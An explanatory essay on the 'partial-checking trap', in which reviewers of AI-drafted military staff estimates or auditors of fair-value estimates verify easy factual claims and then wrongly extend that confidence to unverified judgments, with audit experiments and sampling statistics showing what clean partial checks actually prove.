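# Verifying the easy claims and trusting the hard ones in reviews of AI analysis

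## Easy and hard claims in an AI-drafted staff estimate

The partial-checking trap is an error people make when they review written analysis. A reviewer checks the claims that are quick to confirm, finds them correct, and therefore trusts the rest, which nobody has examined. An auditor can make the same error by adding up the columns of an account and then accepting the forecasts behind them. Artificial intelligence creates new opportunities for this error because a language model (a program that generates text by predicting likely wording) can produce many pages that present figures from tables and judgments about the future in the same confident tone.

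Military staff work routinely mixes easy and hard claims. Before a commander chooses a plan, the staff has to supply distances, fuel rates and unit strengths, and also judge what an enemy will do. A reviewer can check a distance in a minute, but may have no way to verify the judgment about the enemy before the commander has to act on it.

### What a staff estimate contains and who reviews it

A staff estimate is a military staff section's written assessment of a situation and what it means for the commander's options. The US Army calls the version kept up to date a running estimate. *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2* (Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, 2024), a Center for Army Lessons Learned guide on large-scale combat operations (LSCO), quotes the Army's definition of a running estimate as a continuous assessment of whether the current operation is going as the commander intended and whether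 planned operations are "supportable". Under the Army's 2022 planning manual, an estimate covers facts, assumptions, the state of friendly forces, enemy activities and capabilities, civil considerations, and conclusions and recommendations with their risks. The manual's template starts with terrain, weather and forces, then covers the mission and the courses of action (candidate plans for carrying out the mission), and ends with a comparison of those plans and a recommendation.

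Villanueva and colleagues complain that staffs too often brief raw data, such as vehicle counts, and leave the commander to work out what the data mean. They want staffs to brief the conclusions first and keep the data in reserve. In their example, 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, the staff should brief the nine and keep the two, the four and the three ready in case someone wants to verify the work. Anyone who has confirmed those three numbers and the addition has also confirmed the answer, but much of an estimate can't be verified this way. A staff can have every enemy position right and still be wrong about where the enemy will attack, because the same positions fit more than one plan.

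Several people read an estimate before anyone acts on it, starting with the head of the section that produced it. ARSOF History, a publication on the history of Army special operations, explains that Army sections have numbers (1 for personnel, 2 for intelligence, 3 for operations, 4 for logistics, and so on) and that a chief of staff or executive officer supervises all of them. That officer is in the weakest position to check the estimate, because the job requires approving work from half a dozen fields and the officer is expert in perhaps one or two. The commander then decides based on the estimate's conclusions.

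### How a language model comes to draft one

American forces have access to generative AI tools. The Pentagon's generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by the start of July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On 31 August, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil became available on the platform for work with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not a state secret (Oliverio, 2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*).

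Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Army captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie give a firsthand account of drafting with AI during a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana, with a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division. When the division's order arrived, the staff fed it and its supporting documents into an AI tool, which extracted tasks, constraints, command relationships and deadlines. A separate tool generated a structured draft of the mission analysis from documents for officers to refine. For the brigade's own order, the plans officer stood at a map and talked through the operation for twenty minutes while software transcribed him. Half an hour later the staff had a first draft in the Army's format.

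A staff section could produce an estimate by giving a model the higher headquarters' order, the latest reports, the planning tables and the template, then asking it to fill in each heading. Unless someone asks for the distinction, the resulting text may not show which statements are figures the model copied from a table and which are guesses it made about the enemy.

The captains at Fort Polk stopped using AI before that point. Their plans officer built the courses of action by hand with the commander, and people still had to judge the assumptions and risks in the AI-drafted mission analysis. Others have used models for more of the planning. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates courses of action, and warns against relying too heavily on quantitative metrics and algorithmic outputs. Students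 at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College have used a language model in several planning exercises, according to War on the Rocks, and the US Air Force has tested AI-generated attack plans.

### An invented estimate of forty claims

This example is invented, but its planning figures come from the U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (ATP 5-0.2-1, 2020). A brigade is preparing to defend a river line against an attack from the east. Its staff has a language model draft a consolidated estimate, which makes forty claims.

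Thirty of them are easy claims. An easy claim is one that a reviewer can settle quickly against a source, a table or a calculation. Three examples:

- The route from the assembly area to the forward position is 60 kilometres by road.
- An M1 tank moving across country burns 56.6 gallons of fuel an hour.
- Under ATP 5-0.2-1, a defence with less than 24 hours of preparation counts as a hasty defence.

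The other ten are hard claims. A hard claim is an inference, forecast or judgment that no source at hand settles. The draft includes these:

- The enemy's most likely course of action is a main attack along the northern road, with a feint in the south.
- His attack will culminate (run out of the strength to continue) within 36 hours, short of the river.
- Rain on the second day will cut his rate of advance by more than half.

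The remaining easy claims are details such as grid references, unit names, vehicle heights and deadlines from the division's order. The remaining hard ones are judgments such as when the enemy will commit his reserve and which of the brigade's own plans carries the least risk. Where a judgment relies on a report, the count treats the report's content and the judgment as separate claims. For example, the location a report gives for a tank battalion is an easy claim, and the battalion's purpose there is a hard one.

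The division between easy and hard claims differs from the template's division into facts and assumptions. The size of the enemy's fuel stock is a fact, but the brigade may have no way to find it out. A claim that is easy to check may also be hard for the model to get right. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, used the generative AI system Donovan as their case and found that current systems lacked computational and geospatial reasoning. Newer models may do better, but a system with that deficit could get the 60 kilometres wrong, an error any lieutenant with a map could show.

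The mistakes at Fort Polk were mostly of this sort. Section chiefs caught wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that staffs use to control movement), plausible names for control measures that did not exist in the original order, and time-distance calculations that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. On a two-hour march of 60 kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour, that is an error of a quarter to a half. A reviewer can find all of these mistakes by comparing the draft with the order or the map. The captains do not report how many claims the chiefs checked, and their list leaves out any errors that everybody missed. It is therefore good evidence that AI drafts contain easy errors, but almost no evidence of how often their judgments are wrong.

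### Five checks and what they cost

How hard a claim is to verify depends on the time, expertise and access a reviewer needs to find out whether it is right. This varies with the reviewer as well as the claim. An engineer who knows the local soil can assess the claim about rain far more easily than a personnel officer can, and an analyst with access to intercepted messages may confirm an attack route that looks like conjecture to everyone else.

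"Checking a claim" can mean at least five things. They appear here in their usual order of rising cost.

| Check | Example from the invented estimate | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited source exist? | Is there an Army publication ATP 5-0.2-1? | A search of a few seconds |
| Does the source contain the claim? | Is 56.6 gallons an hour the M1's cross-country figure in the fuel table? | The document, and a minute to find the page |
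| Is the claim true? | Do this brigade's tanks burn that much on this ground? | Fuel records or another independent source |
| Does it support the point? | Do planning rates for difficult ground bear on the effect of rain? | A grasp of the argument and of the subject |
| Does the conclusion follow? | Do the positions, roads and forecast together make a northern attack the most likely? | Expertise, and time to work through rival explanations |

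A claim that passes the second check may still be wrong, as the *Staff Reference Guide* shows. Its appendix on movement gives the planning rate for an AH-64E Apache helicopter as 160 gallons of fuel an hour, while its appendix on supply gives 175. Both tables have the Apache burning 1,072 pounds of fuel an hour, which is 160 gallons at the 6.7 pounds per gallon that the neighbouring rows imply. The higher figure may include a margin, but a draft with either number would pass the first two checks. For bulk fuel, the U.S. Army advises planners to consult its planning software and the unit's own records for more current figures, which amounts to advising the third check.

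It is harder to judge whether a source supports a claim, and a good citation can make a claim look supported when it isn't. Suppose the model cites the guide's table of rates of advance against opposition for its claim about rain. The table exists, but it has no entry for rain. It does show that a mounted attacker with five times the defender's strength, facing a prepared defence, covers 1.5 kilometres an hour on unrestricted terrain and 0.6 on severely restricted terrain. That drop of 60 per cent makes "more than half" look well founded. Someone still has to judge whether a day of rain would turn this ground from unrestricted to severely restricted, which depends on the soil, the drainage, the enemy's vehicles and whether they leave the roads.

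The last step of the claim about culmination is the hard one to verify. The same Army guide warns that fuel can decide when a force culminates, but the M1 consumption figures in the estimate are for the defender's tanks. Even with an exact rate for the enemy's tanks, a reviewer wouldn't know how much fuel would reach them or how far they would get before it ran out. Surprise alone could change that distance several-fold. Against a hasty defence on open ground, the planning rate for the same five-to-one attacker is 2.6 kilometres an hour. The Army multiplies its rates by 1.3 for minor surprise and by 5 for complete surprise, which gives about 3.4 or 13 kilometres an hour on the first day. A reviewer can confirm the planning rate, both multipliers and the arithmetic in a couple of minutes and still not know which multiplier will apply.

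Nobody can check directly whether a forecast is true until the event, and by then the commander has already decided. Before the decision, reviewers can only check whether the evidence supports the forecast and whether the conclusion follows, and these two checks take the most work.

### Not checking, checking the easy part, and the trap

An executive officer who signs the estimate without opening it may be negligent or may have had no time. But he has no findings of his own to mislead him, and if someone asks what he verified, he would have to admit that he verified nothing.

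Another officer works through the thirty easy claims and finds them all correct. She tells the commander that the figures and references are sound and that she has not assessed the ten judgments, so he knows which claims are still open. Checking only the easy claims can be a sensible use of her time, because errors in them take little effort to find and can kill people. The captains writing for the Modern War Institute warn that any one of the errors at Fort Polk could have led to fratricide or a missed linkup if it had gone out in an order and a unit had acted on it.

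Suppose instead that she makes the same thirty checks with the same results, then tells the commander that the estimate is reliable. This is the partial-checking trap. Her checks covered three quarters of the claims but none of the judgments, and she has extended the confidence she gained from the distances and fuel rates to the northern attack, the 36 hours and the rain. Someone watching her work would have seen no difference between the two cases, because the difference lies in how far she trusts the hard claims afterwards.

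No one knows how often staff officers verify the easy claims in AI drafts and trust the hard ones. The Army has experimented with generative AI in planning events and command exercises for several years, but *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes its true effect on human thinking and decisions as unexplored.

She has some reason for her added trust. Errors can share a cause. A model that misread the division's order might get both the deadlines and the enemy's intentions wrong, so correct deadlines would be some evidence that it got the intentions right. Errors can also build on one another, as when a wrong distance leads to a wrong arrival time and then a bad plan. And a human author who is careful with small things may also be careful with large ones. But copying a number from a table and predicting an opponent are different tasks, and a drafter can be excellent at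 the first and poor at the second. The number of claims she checks also matters. Even if she checks twenty of forty claims and finds no errors, there may be errors in the other twenty.

In principle, passing easy checks is evidence about the hard claims only if a draft with bad judgments is more likely to fail those checks than a draft with good ones. Whether this is true of AI-drafted analysis is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by type of document.

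## Auditors who check the arithmetic and accept the assumptions

Auditors of company accounts have long reviewed documents that mix easy and hard claims, and accounting researchers have studied how auditors divide their effort between the two. The most useful evidence concerns assets that nobody has recently bought or sold. If a company bought a building last week, the price is easy to check. If it has owned the building for twenty years, today's value is a judgment, although the balance sheet shows it as a number like any other.

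### How an auditor tests an estimate

An asset's fair value is the price it would fetch in an orderly sale. American accounting rules sort fair values into three levels, and the third is for assets with so little market activity that the company has to estimate the price with a model. For a rental building, the model is usually a discounted cash flow model. Management forecasts the rents and costs for some years, adds a terminal value for the years after that, and converts everything into today's money at a discount rate, because money due later is worth less.

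Maksymov, Nelson and Kinney (2012), in *Effects of Procedure Frame, Procedure Verifiability, and Audit Efficiency Pressure*, built an experiment around such a building. The client's model valued it at $10.6 million, and misstatements totalling $250,000 would count as material, meaning large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. An auditor can trace the rents to the leases (auditors call this vouching), redo the calculation and confirm that the result matches the balance sheet. She also has to judge whether the forecasts and the discount rate are reasonable, which she can't do by checking them against a lease or ledger.

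A simplified, invented example shows how much the building's value depends on that judgment. If the building earned $742,000 a year for ever, its value at a 7 per cent discount rate would be 742,000 ÷ 0.07, or $10.6 million. At 7.2 per cent it would be about $10.3 million, a difference of nearly $300,000, which is already material. The auditor could check every dollar of rent against its supporting documents and repeat the division correctly without learning which rate is right.

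The rules do require her to look at the rate. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies, allows three approaches to an estimate. Its *Audit Focus* (2025) sets them out for smaller firms. An auditor can test the company's own process, develop an independent figure to compare with the company's, or look at what happened after the balance-sheet date, such as a sale of the building. If she tests the company's process, she has to evaluate the significant assumptions one by one and in combination. She compares them with market conditions, the company's past experience and the assumptions it makes elsewhere in its accounts.

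### Verifying management's numbers one at a time

In practice, auditors mostly work within management's model. Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed 24 very experienced auditors about fair values, impairments (write-downs of assets that have lost value) and other complex estimates. The auditors overwhelmingly chose to audit the details of management's estimate, and described verifying its elements one at a time. The researchers concluded that this approach led auditors to rely too much on management's process and too little on critical analysis of the estimate as a whole.

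The auditors' own accounts of what went wrong fit that reading. They had failed to notice when an estimate conflicted with other company data or with conditions outside the company. Suppose a landlord's valuation assumes full occupancy while its budget assumes that a large tenant will leave. Each figure may have a supporting document, so an auditor who checks the figures separately can miss the conflict. The auditors had also relied on valuation specialists to identify and challenge the critical assumptions.

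Griffith and colleagues attribute this to standards and firm practices rather than laziness. They say that standards and firm policies emphasise verifying management's model, and that firms divide the necessary knowledge between auditors and specialists. Piecemeal verification works well for accounts with little uncertainty, such as cash or invoices, but firms carried it over to estimates, where it probably works less well. They argue that these habits defeat auditors' good-faith attempts at scepticism.

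Their work also covered inspection reports, in which the PCAOB describes faults it has found in audits. *How Do Auditors Order Their Tasks* (Mocadlo, 2016) reports their finding that 68.6 per cent of the deficiencies in the 2007 and 2008 reports involved subjective work, such as auditing fair values, impairments and other estimates. (Maksymov and colleagues, citing a 2012 draft of the same research, date the reports to 2008 and 2009.) This is a share of the faults that inspectors found, so it would rise if they spent more of their time on estimates, and it doesn't measure how often auditors handled estimates badly.

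The interviews with 24 people about how they work are good evidence of a common method, but they can't show how many wrong valuations got through. They also don't establish that auditors trusted the assumptions *because* the arithmetic held up. Auditors could have accepted an assumption because they deferred to a specialist or had no better figure.

### Forty-nine managers budget their hours

Maksymov and colleagues studied how managers decide how much work each part of an audit should get. They recruited 49 audit managers and senior managers from two of the Big Four accounting firms. The participants averaged 10.7 years of experience and had worked on about ten audits involving a valuation model. Each budgeted hours for a more junior auditor to carry out 15 procedures on the $10.6 million building.

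The experiment varied the wording of the procedures and the time pressure. Half the managers saw the usual positive wording, for example to assess whether management's forecasts "have been accurate historically". The other half had to assess whether the forecasts had *not* been accurate. The two questions have the same answer, so they logically require the same work. Every manager also budgeted twice, first with time to spare and then after a message from the partner in charge asking for the minimum that would still meet the audit's objectives.

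Afterwards the managers rated, from 1 to 7, how well a reviewer could tell that the junior auditor had done each procedure properly. They called this verifiability, though it differs slightly from how easily an auditor can settle a claim. The table gives six of the procedures, with the average hours budgeted when time was plentiful.

| Procedure | Managers who rated it more verifiable than their own average | Hours, positive wording | Hours, negative wording |
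|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the fair value to the financial statements | 94% | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Recalculate the terminal value | 86% | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| Test whether the inputs have enough evidence behind them | 43% | 5.32 | 6.74 |
| Assess whether the method and assumptions are appropriate | 34% | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| Assess whether the significant assumptions give a reasonable basis | 23% | 3.08 | 3.41 |
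| Determine whether the model includes all significant assumptions | 17% | 3.84 | 3.11 |

Recalculation came out as highly verifiable, and work on assumptions as much less so. Testing the inputs fell in between and took the most time. Matching a rent to a lease is quick, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

The managers planned the fewest hours for the whole programme, 26.25, when the wording was positive and the budget was tight. They planned 41.55 hours, the most and 58 per cent more, when the wording was negative and the budget was loose. Negative wording added about seven hours under either budget, and relaxing the budget added about eight.

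Negative wording added an average of 0.75 hours to procedures of lower verifiability, about three times the 0.26 hours it added to those of higher verifiability, as Maksymov and colleagues had predicted. An auditor trying to establish that an assumption is appropriate tends to look for support, and can usually find some, while one who asks whether it is inappropriate has a reason to look for contrary evidence. These tendencies have little effect on a recalculation.

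The threefold difference is less secure than it sounds. It comes from 49 people and depends on splitting each manager's ratings into high and low, since the raw ratings gave no significant result. It also varied between procedures, and for the last one in the table, negative wording was associated with fewer hours. These figures come from the 2012 working paper. Maksymov, Nelson and Kinney (2018) published the study in a journal as *Budgeting audit time*, with a subtitle that still includes wording and verifiability but no longer includes pressure for efficiency.

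More hours don't necessarily make an audit better. The experiment had no correct budget, so 41.55 hours may have been too many or 26.25 too few, and nobody carried out the audit to see what it would catch. *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates* (Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues, 2015) did measure detection, in a separate experiment. It found that auditors became better at identifying unreasonable estimates after an intervention that changed how they thought, and that the improvement did not come simply from working harder.

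The managers expressed almost as much confidence in a smaller audit as in a larger one. After setting each budget, they estimated the chance that the accounts would be free of material misstatement if the audit followed that budget and found nothing wrong. When the partner asked for savings, they cut the average procedure from 2.55 hours to 2.00, more than a fifth, but their average estimate fell only from 73 to 71 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They may have believed they were cutting waste, or been reluctant to admit to more risk.

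The auditors did not notice the influence of wording either. When asked directly, 27 of the 49 said it would make no difference to their plans, but they still gave extra hours to the less verifiable procedures when the wording was negative. Another 16 named a direction, and 11 of them expected positive wording to require more work, the opposite of what the experiment found.

### Which task suffers when time runs out

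Mocadlo studied the next stage, when auditors carry out the work. His experiment used 113 auditors from three large firms, mostly senior associates, with about three years' experience on average. Each had two tasks to do by a deadline and chose which to do first.

In the objective task, auditors matched five sales to their invoices and shipping documents, which contained three planted errors. In the subjective task, they independently estimated what a company would owe to workers exposed to a hazardous chemical and compared their estimate with the company's own figure. They could calculate from company-wide totals, break the claims down by size, or break them down by both size and country. The finer breakdowns take longer but give a more precise test. Auditors scored one, two or three points depending on which method they used, and zero if they omitted the calculation, got it wrong or used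 another approach.

This scoring reflects the difference between following the letter of an instruction and following its spirit. Mocadlo argues that the two barely differ in a matching task, because the numbers on an invoice and a shipping document either agree or they don't. They can differ widely when the task is to make an estimate, because an auditor who has formed even a crude expectation has done what the programme requires.

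His real example is WorldCom, the American telecommunications company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2002. The company recorded a large part of its line costs as investments instead of expenses, which kept the ratio of those costs to revenue steady while the industry declined. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, compared the ratio with previous years and found nothing to explain. The official investigation concluded that Andersen appeared "comforted by the absence of variances". The firm did no follow-up work because the ratio was steady, although a steady ratio in a falling market should have worried it.

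In the experiment, 67 of the 113 auditors chose the objective task first, more than chance would explain. This preference was modest, and the order in which the instructions described the tasks had a stronger effect. When the instructions described the objective task first, 43 of 56 auditors started with it, compared with 24 of 57 when the subjective task was described first.

Each of the two tasks took an estimated ten minutes, and half an hour would have been comfortable for both. Some auditors had 25 minutes and the rest had 15. Those who did the objective task first found about as many planted errors in it with 15 minutes (2.06 on average) as with 25 (2.00), but their score on the subjective task fell from 1.94 to 0.94 under the shorter limit. Among those who had also been warned that the liability was high-risk, time spent on the subjective task dropped from about six minutes to under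 two.

Mocadlo reads this as auditors saving time where the instructions leave room for it. But among auditors who did the subjective task first, the objective score fell more, from 2.16 errors found to 1.19, while the subjective score fell from 2.21 to 1.93. In both groups, the score on the task done last fell by about a point. Even the crudest complete calculation earned one point, so an average of 0.94 means that some auditors scored zero, which looks more like failing to finish the task than doing the minimum it required. The auditors also chose their own order, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

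The experiment supports a narrower claim. Auditors tend to start with the objective work, and when they do and time is short, they have only the remaining time for the work that requires judgment.

Some participants received a warning that the liability carried a high inherent risk, meaning it was especially prone to misstatement, while the sales were low-risk. They were not significantly more likely to start with the liability (27 of 61, against 19 of 52 without the warning), and they did no better on it. This was a weak test of warnings, because only 61 of the 113 participants could later recall both risk levels correctly, so many of those warned may not have taken in the warning.

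### What a later inspector can see

Both experiments start from a plausible incentive. If an auditor skips a recalculation, a later inspector can see that it is missing from the file, and if she gets it wrong, the inspector can find the error by redoing it. If she spends ten minutes on a discount rate that deserved two days, she may still write in the file that she considered the rate and found it reasonable. The inspector can confirm that she wrote this, but has much more trouble judging how well she considered the rate.

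Mocadlo points out that missing a deadline or a budget has immediate consequences, while inspectors examine only a fraction of audits and few audit failures come to light. An auditor who is short of time therefore has a reason to spend less of it on judgment. Maksymov and colleagues add that an audit concentrated on the verifiable steps can look like a lot of work. Griffith and colleagues say that the way regulators inspect audits reinforces the habit of piecemeal verification.

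The experiments only partly support this argument. When the partner asked for savings, managers did not cut the less verifiable procedures most, as they should have if they were protecting the visible work. With positive wording, they cut those procedures from 2.61 hours to 2.01 and the more verifiable ones from 2.03 to 1.49, a slightly larger cut in proportion. The less verifiable procedures also received more hours to begin with. Maksymov and colleagues suggest that the shift toward verifiable work may happen later, when the people doing the work decide how to spend their time. Mocadlo found a mild preference for objective work and an ambiguous drop in performance at that stage.

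There is also the awkward fact that inspectors found more than two thirds of their deficiencies in the very area where shallow work should be hard to see. The PCAOB's recent guidance suggests an explanation. Its staff published *Audit Focus* in May 2025 because they were still finding faults in how auditors test estimates, and among the most common at firms that audit smaller companies were these:

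- The auditor did not identify which assumptions were significant.
- The auditor traced the assumptions to internal or external data and went no further in judging whether they were reasonable.
- The auditor only asked management about the assumptions, redid the calculations, or did both.

In each case, an inspector can tell from the file that a step is missing. An inspector doesn't need to know the right discount rate to see that the auditor never evaluated the one used. So inspections can push auditors to write something about every assumption but still be poor at distinguishing thorough evaluations from superficial ones. No one has measured how often superficial evaluations pass inspection.

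### The sharp fall in deficiencies

The most recent figures look much better. In August 2026 the PCAOB released reports on its 2025 inspections of the six largest US firms. People quote the rate of "Part I.A" deficiencies, a term that the PCAOB's *2025 inspection report on KPMG LLP* (2026) reserves for failures so significant that, in the regulator's view, the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its audit opinion. According to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, the combined rate for the Big Four was 26 per cent of inspected audits in 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. The other two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were at 34 and 33 per cent.

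A commentator on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) doubts that the Big Four improved this much in a year. The earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14 to 17 per cent, and EY's rate fell from 28 per cent to 5 per cent. The commentator used the AI model Claude to calculate the odds of the Big Four's overall drop arising by chance, checked the calculation, and put the odds at about 1 in 14,000. That effectively rules out chance, but the result would be the same whether the audits got better or the inspections got easier.

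The evidence that inspections became easier is circumstantial. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. The 2024 reports on the Big Four all had the same date, but the 2025 reports are dated from 21 May to 22 July 2026. The commentator suspects that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings from the drafts, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

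However, part of the fall in deficiencies probably predates the new board. Bloomberg Law's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) quoted the PCAOB's acting chair in September 2025, five months before the new chair took office, as saying that preliminary results already showed fewer deficiencies. Political pressure on the regulator had begun by then, though. The commentator also complained that the PCAOB had offered no study of the improvement. The PCAOB has since released a staff update on the 2025 inspections, which its *All Auditor Updates* (2026) lists under 22 October.

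Even if the whole improvement is real, it is little evidence that auditors are testing assumptions better, because the headline rate counts serious deficiencies of every kind. Inspectors faulted three of 64 EY audits, and Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* lists the areas concerned as revenue, income taxes and insurance balances. The insurance balances included reserves, which are estimates of future claims.

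The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, adds that the 312 audits inspected at the six firms included only one restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. This is reassuring about errors in general but a poor test of judgment, since a company doesn't normally restate its accounts when an estimate that was reasonable at the time turns out wrong.

### Management has motives, and can answer questions

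The comparison between a company's valuation and an AI-drafted staff estimate fails in several ways, starting with motive. Managers often gain from a high valuation, so an auditor knows to suspect that the figure is too high. A language model has no financial stake in the northern road. Its judgments may still be biased, but the reviewer can't work out the direction of the bias by asking who benefits.

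An author's motive also affects how much correct easy claims reveal about the hard ones. A manager who wants to inflate the value of a building has good reason to get the arithmetic right and exaggerate through the discount rate, which nobody can prove wrong, so the correct arithmetic is almost no evidence about the assumptions. If a model's errors are unintentional, they aren't deliberately placed in the hard claims. Its easy claims could therefore be better evidence about the hard ones than a manager's would be, provided that its errors share a cause.

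Auditors can also question management. When a valuation depends on what a company intends to do, PCAOB standards direct the auditor to consider the company's record of carrying out earlier plans, its budgets and board minutes, its stated reasons, and its ability to follow through. A reviewer can ask a language model why it predicted that the main attack would come in the north, and the answer may contain an argument worth checking. But the model generates that answer when asked, and the answer may not describe how the judgment got into the draft. The reviewer has no minutes of an earlier discussion to compare it with.

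A valuation model is also easier to probe than prose. Anyone with the spreadsheet can change 7 per cent to 7.2 and see the building's value fall by $300,000, which at least shows how much the value depends on that assumption. The forecast that the enemy will culminate within 36 hours is given as a sentence, so a reviewer has no inputs to change unless the staff asks for the calculation behind it.

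## What twenty clean checks prove about a forty-claim estimate

Auditors seldom have time to examine every item in an account, so they examine a sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. Auditing standards set conditions for doing this. With those conditions and a little probability, we can work out what a reviewer knows after checking part of the invented estimate for the river line.

The estimate makes thirty easy claims and ten hard ones. Suppose the reviewer has time for twenty checks. She numbers the easy claims, draws twenty at random, and checks each against its source or a calculation. She finds no errors, so she has what is called a clean sample.

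### Every item needs a chance of selection

In the United States, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, *AS 2315*, requires an auditor who wants to evaluate a whole account from a sample to choose items in a way likely to make the sample representative: "All items in the population should have an opportunity to be selected." The FRC, the British audit regulator, defines the population as both the data the auditor samples from and the data the auditor wants to draw conclusions about, so the two have to be the same.

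The international standard, ISA 530, has the same rule. The text adopted by the AUASB, the Australian standard-setter, requires auditors to select items so that each one in the population has a chance of selection. The IAASB (2026), which issues the international standards, proposed revisions to three of them in August, but not to ISA 530.

Items don't need an equal chance of being selected. The PCAOB accepts methods that make a large invoice more likely to be selected than a small one. But a sample can't support a conclusion about an item that had no chance of being selected.

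Auditors may also pick items for a reason, such as every invoice above a certain amount or every entry that looks suspicious. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, on audit evidence, allows this but does not count it as sampling, and an auditor can't project the results to the entire population. Picking claims because they are quick to check is the same kind of selection. The reviewer drew at random, but only from the easy claims, so she can project her results only to those.

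If the reviewer had drawn her twenty claims from all forty, on average five would have been hard claims that she couldn't settle. Under the AUASB text, an auditor must count a selected item as an error if she can't carry out the planned test or a suitable alternative. Under the PCAOB rules, auditors ordinarily do the same when they test whether a company followed its own procedures. An auditor therefore can't get a clean result by dropping the items she can't test. If no alternative test was available, the reviewer would have had to report about fifteen passes and five errors.

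The chance that twenty claims drawn at random from the forty would all be easy is 1 in 4,588. A reviewer whose twenty checks were all easy almost certainly didn't choose them at random from the whole estimate, even if she believes she did.

### At most two errors among the thirty

Suppose exactly one of the thirty easy claims is wrong. The reviewer misses it if it is among the ten she didn't check, and the chance of that is 10/30, or 33 per cent. If two are wrong, the sample is clean only if both are among those ten, and the chance falls to 10/30 × 9/29, or about 10 per cent. Each further error makes a clean sample less likely.

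| Wrong claims among the 30 | Chance that 20 random checks find none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% |
| 2 | 10.3% |
| 3 | 3.0% |
| 4 | 0.8% |

By convention, a 95 per cent limit excludes any number of errors that would produce a sample this clean less than 5 per cent of the time. If three of the thirty easy claims were wrong, a sample this clean would occur only 3 per cent of the time, so the limit excludes three errors but not two. The reviewer can therefore report, at the 95 per cent level, that at most two of the easy claims are wrong. *Confidence bounds for the mean of a bounded population* sets out this method for samples from small populations. ASTM, which publishes industrial standards, also has a practice for clean random samples from a finite lot.

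The limit means that if there had been three or more errors, she would have had at most a 3 per cent chance of seeing none. People often misread limits like this one as a 95 per cent probability of two errors or fewer, but that probability would also depend on how accurate such drafts usually are.

The sample is much weaker evidence that the thirty claims contain no errors at all. A single error would escape her a third of the time, so her confidence in a perfect list can't exceed 67 per cent, the share of the list she checked. Wright (1990) showed in *When Zero Defectives Appear in a Sample* that the same limit applies to any clean sample from a finite set. He wrote it to help people who have to talk investigators and decision makers out of declaring that there are no defects.

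The limit of two applies only to this document. She might also want to know how often the model gets such claims wrong in general. If its error rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance of twenty correct claims in a row is (1 − p)^20. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 per cent, so twenty clean checks are compatible with an error rate up to that level.

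*R-BED (2026)*, a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the same formula and shows that it takes 29 clean trials to bring the limit below 10 per cent and 299 to bring it below 1 per cent. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who can tolerate an error rate of 5 per cent may be satisfied with 60 clean items. The rule of three approximates the limit as 3/n after n clean trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a procedure, for series of more than 30 patients. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, applied it to a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages. By this rule, up to 15 per cent of pages could still have a typo, close to the exact figure of 14 per cent.

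All of these limits assume that checking a wrong claim always exposes the error. In its discussion of nonsampling risk, the PCAOB warns that an auditor may fail to recognise a misstatement in a document he is examining, and that examining every document would not solve the problem. The detection probability is the chance that checking a wrong claim exposes the error. If the reviewer's detection probability is 90 per cent, three wrong claims would get past her 5.7 per cent of the time, and her limit rises from two errors to three.

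### The ten claims outside the sample

The reviewer drew her random sample only from the easy claims, so the sampling calculation sets no limit on errors among the ten hard ones. Even if all ten were wrong, she could have gotten the same twenty passes. Her upper limit for the whole estimate is therefore two errors among the easy claims plus ten among the hard ones, or 12 of 40.

Twelve is the largest number of errors consistent with the sample. It isn't an estimate, and nobody would expect a competent draft to get every judgment wrong. She reaches it the way an auditor would. When auditors sort items into groups, called strata, before sampling, the PCAOB has them project the results for each stratum separately and then add them up. Here the easy claims are one stratum and the hard claims are the other, and the hard claims have no results to project.

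Suppose she forgets how she chose the twenty claims and treats them as a random sample of all forty. If four of the forty were wrong, the chance of missing all four would be 20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 × 17/37, or 5.3 per cent. With five it would be 2.4 per cent. She would report that at most four claims in the estimate are wrong. Because her sample was not random, that limit is only a third of the correct figure.

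More work on the easy claims makes this mistake worse. If she checks all thirty and finds no error, she knows that the easy claims are right, and the limit for the whole estimate is ten errors. If she treats the thirty as a random sample of the forty, she gets a limit of two, so the overstatement grows from a factor of three to a factor of five. Under the PCAOB's evidence standard, an auditor can't make up for poor-quality evidence by obtaining more of the same type, and quality includes relevance to the assertion being tested.

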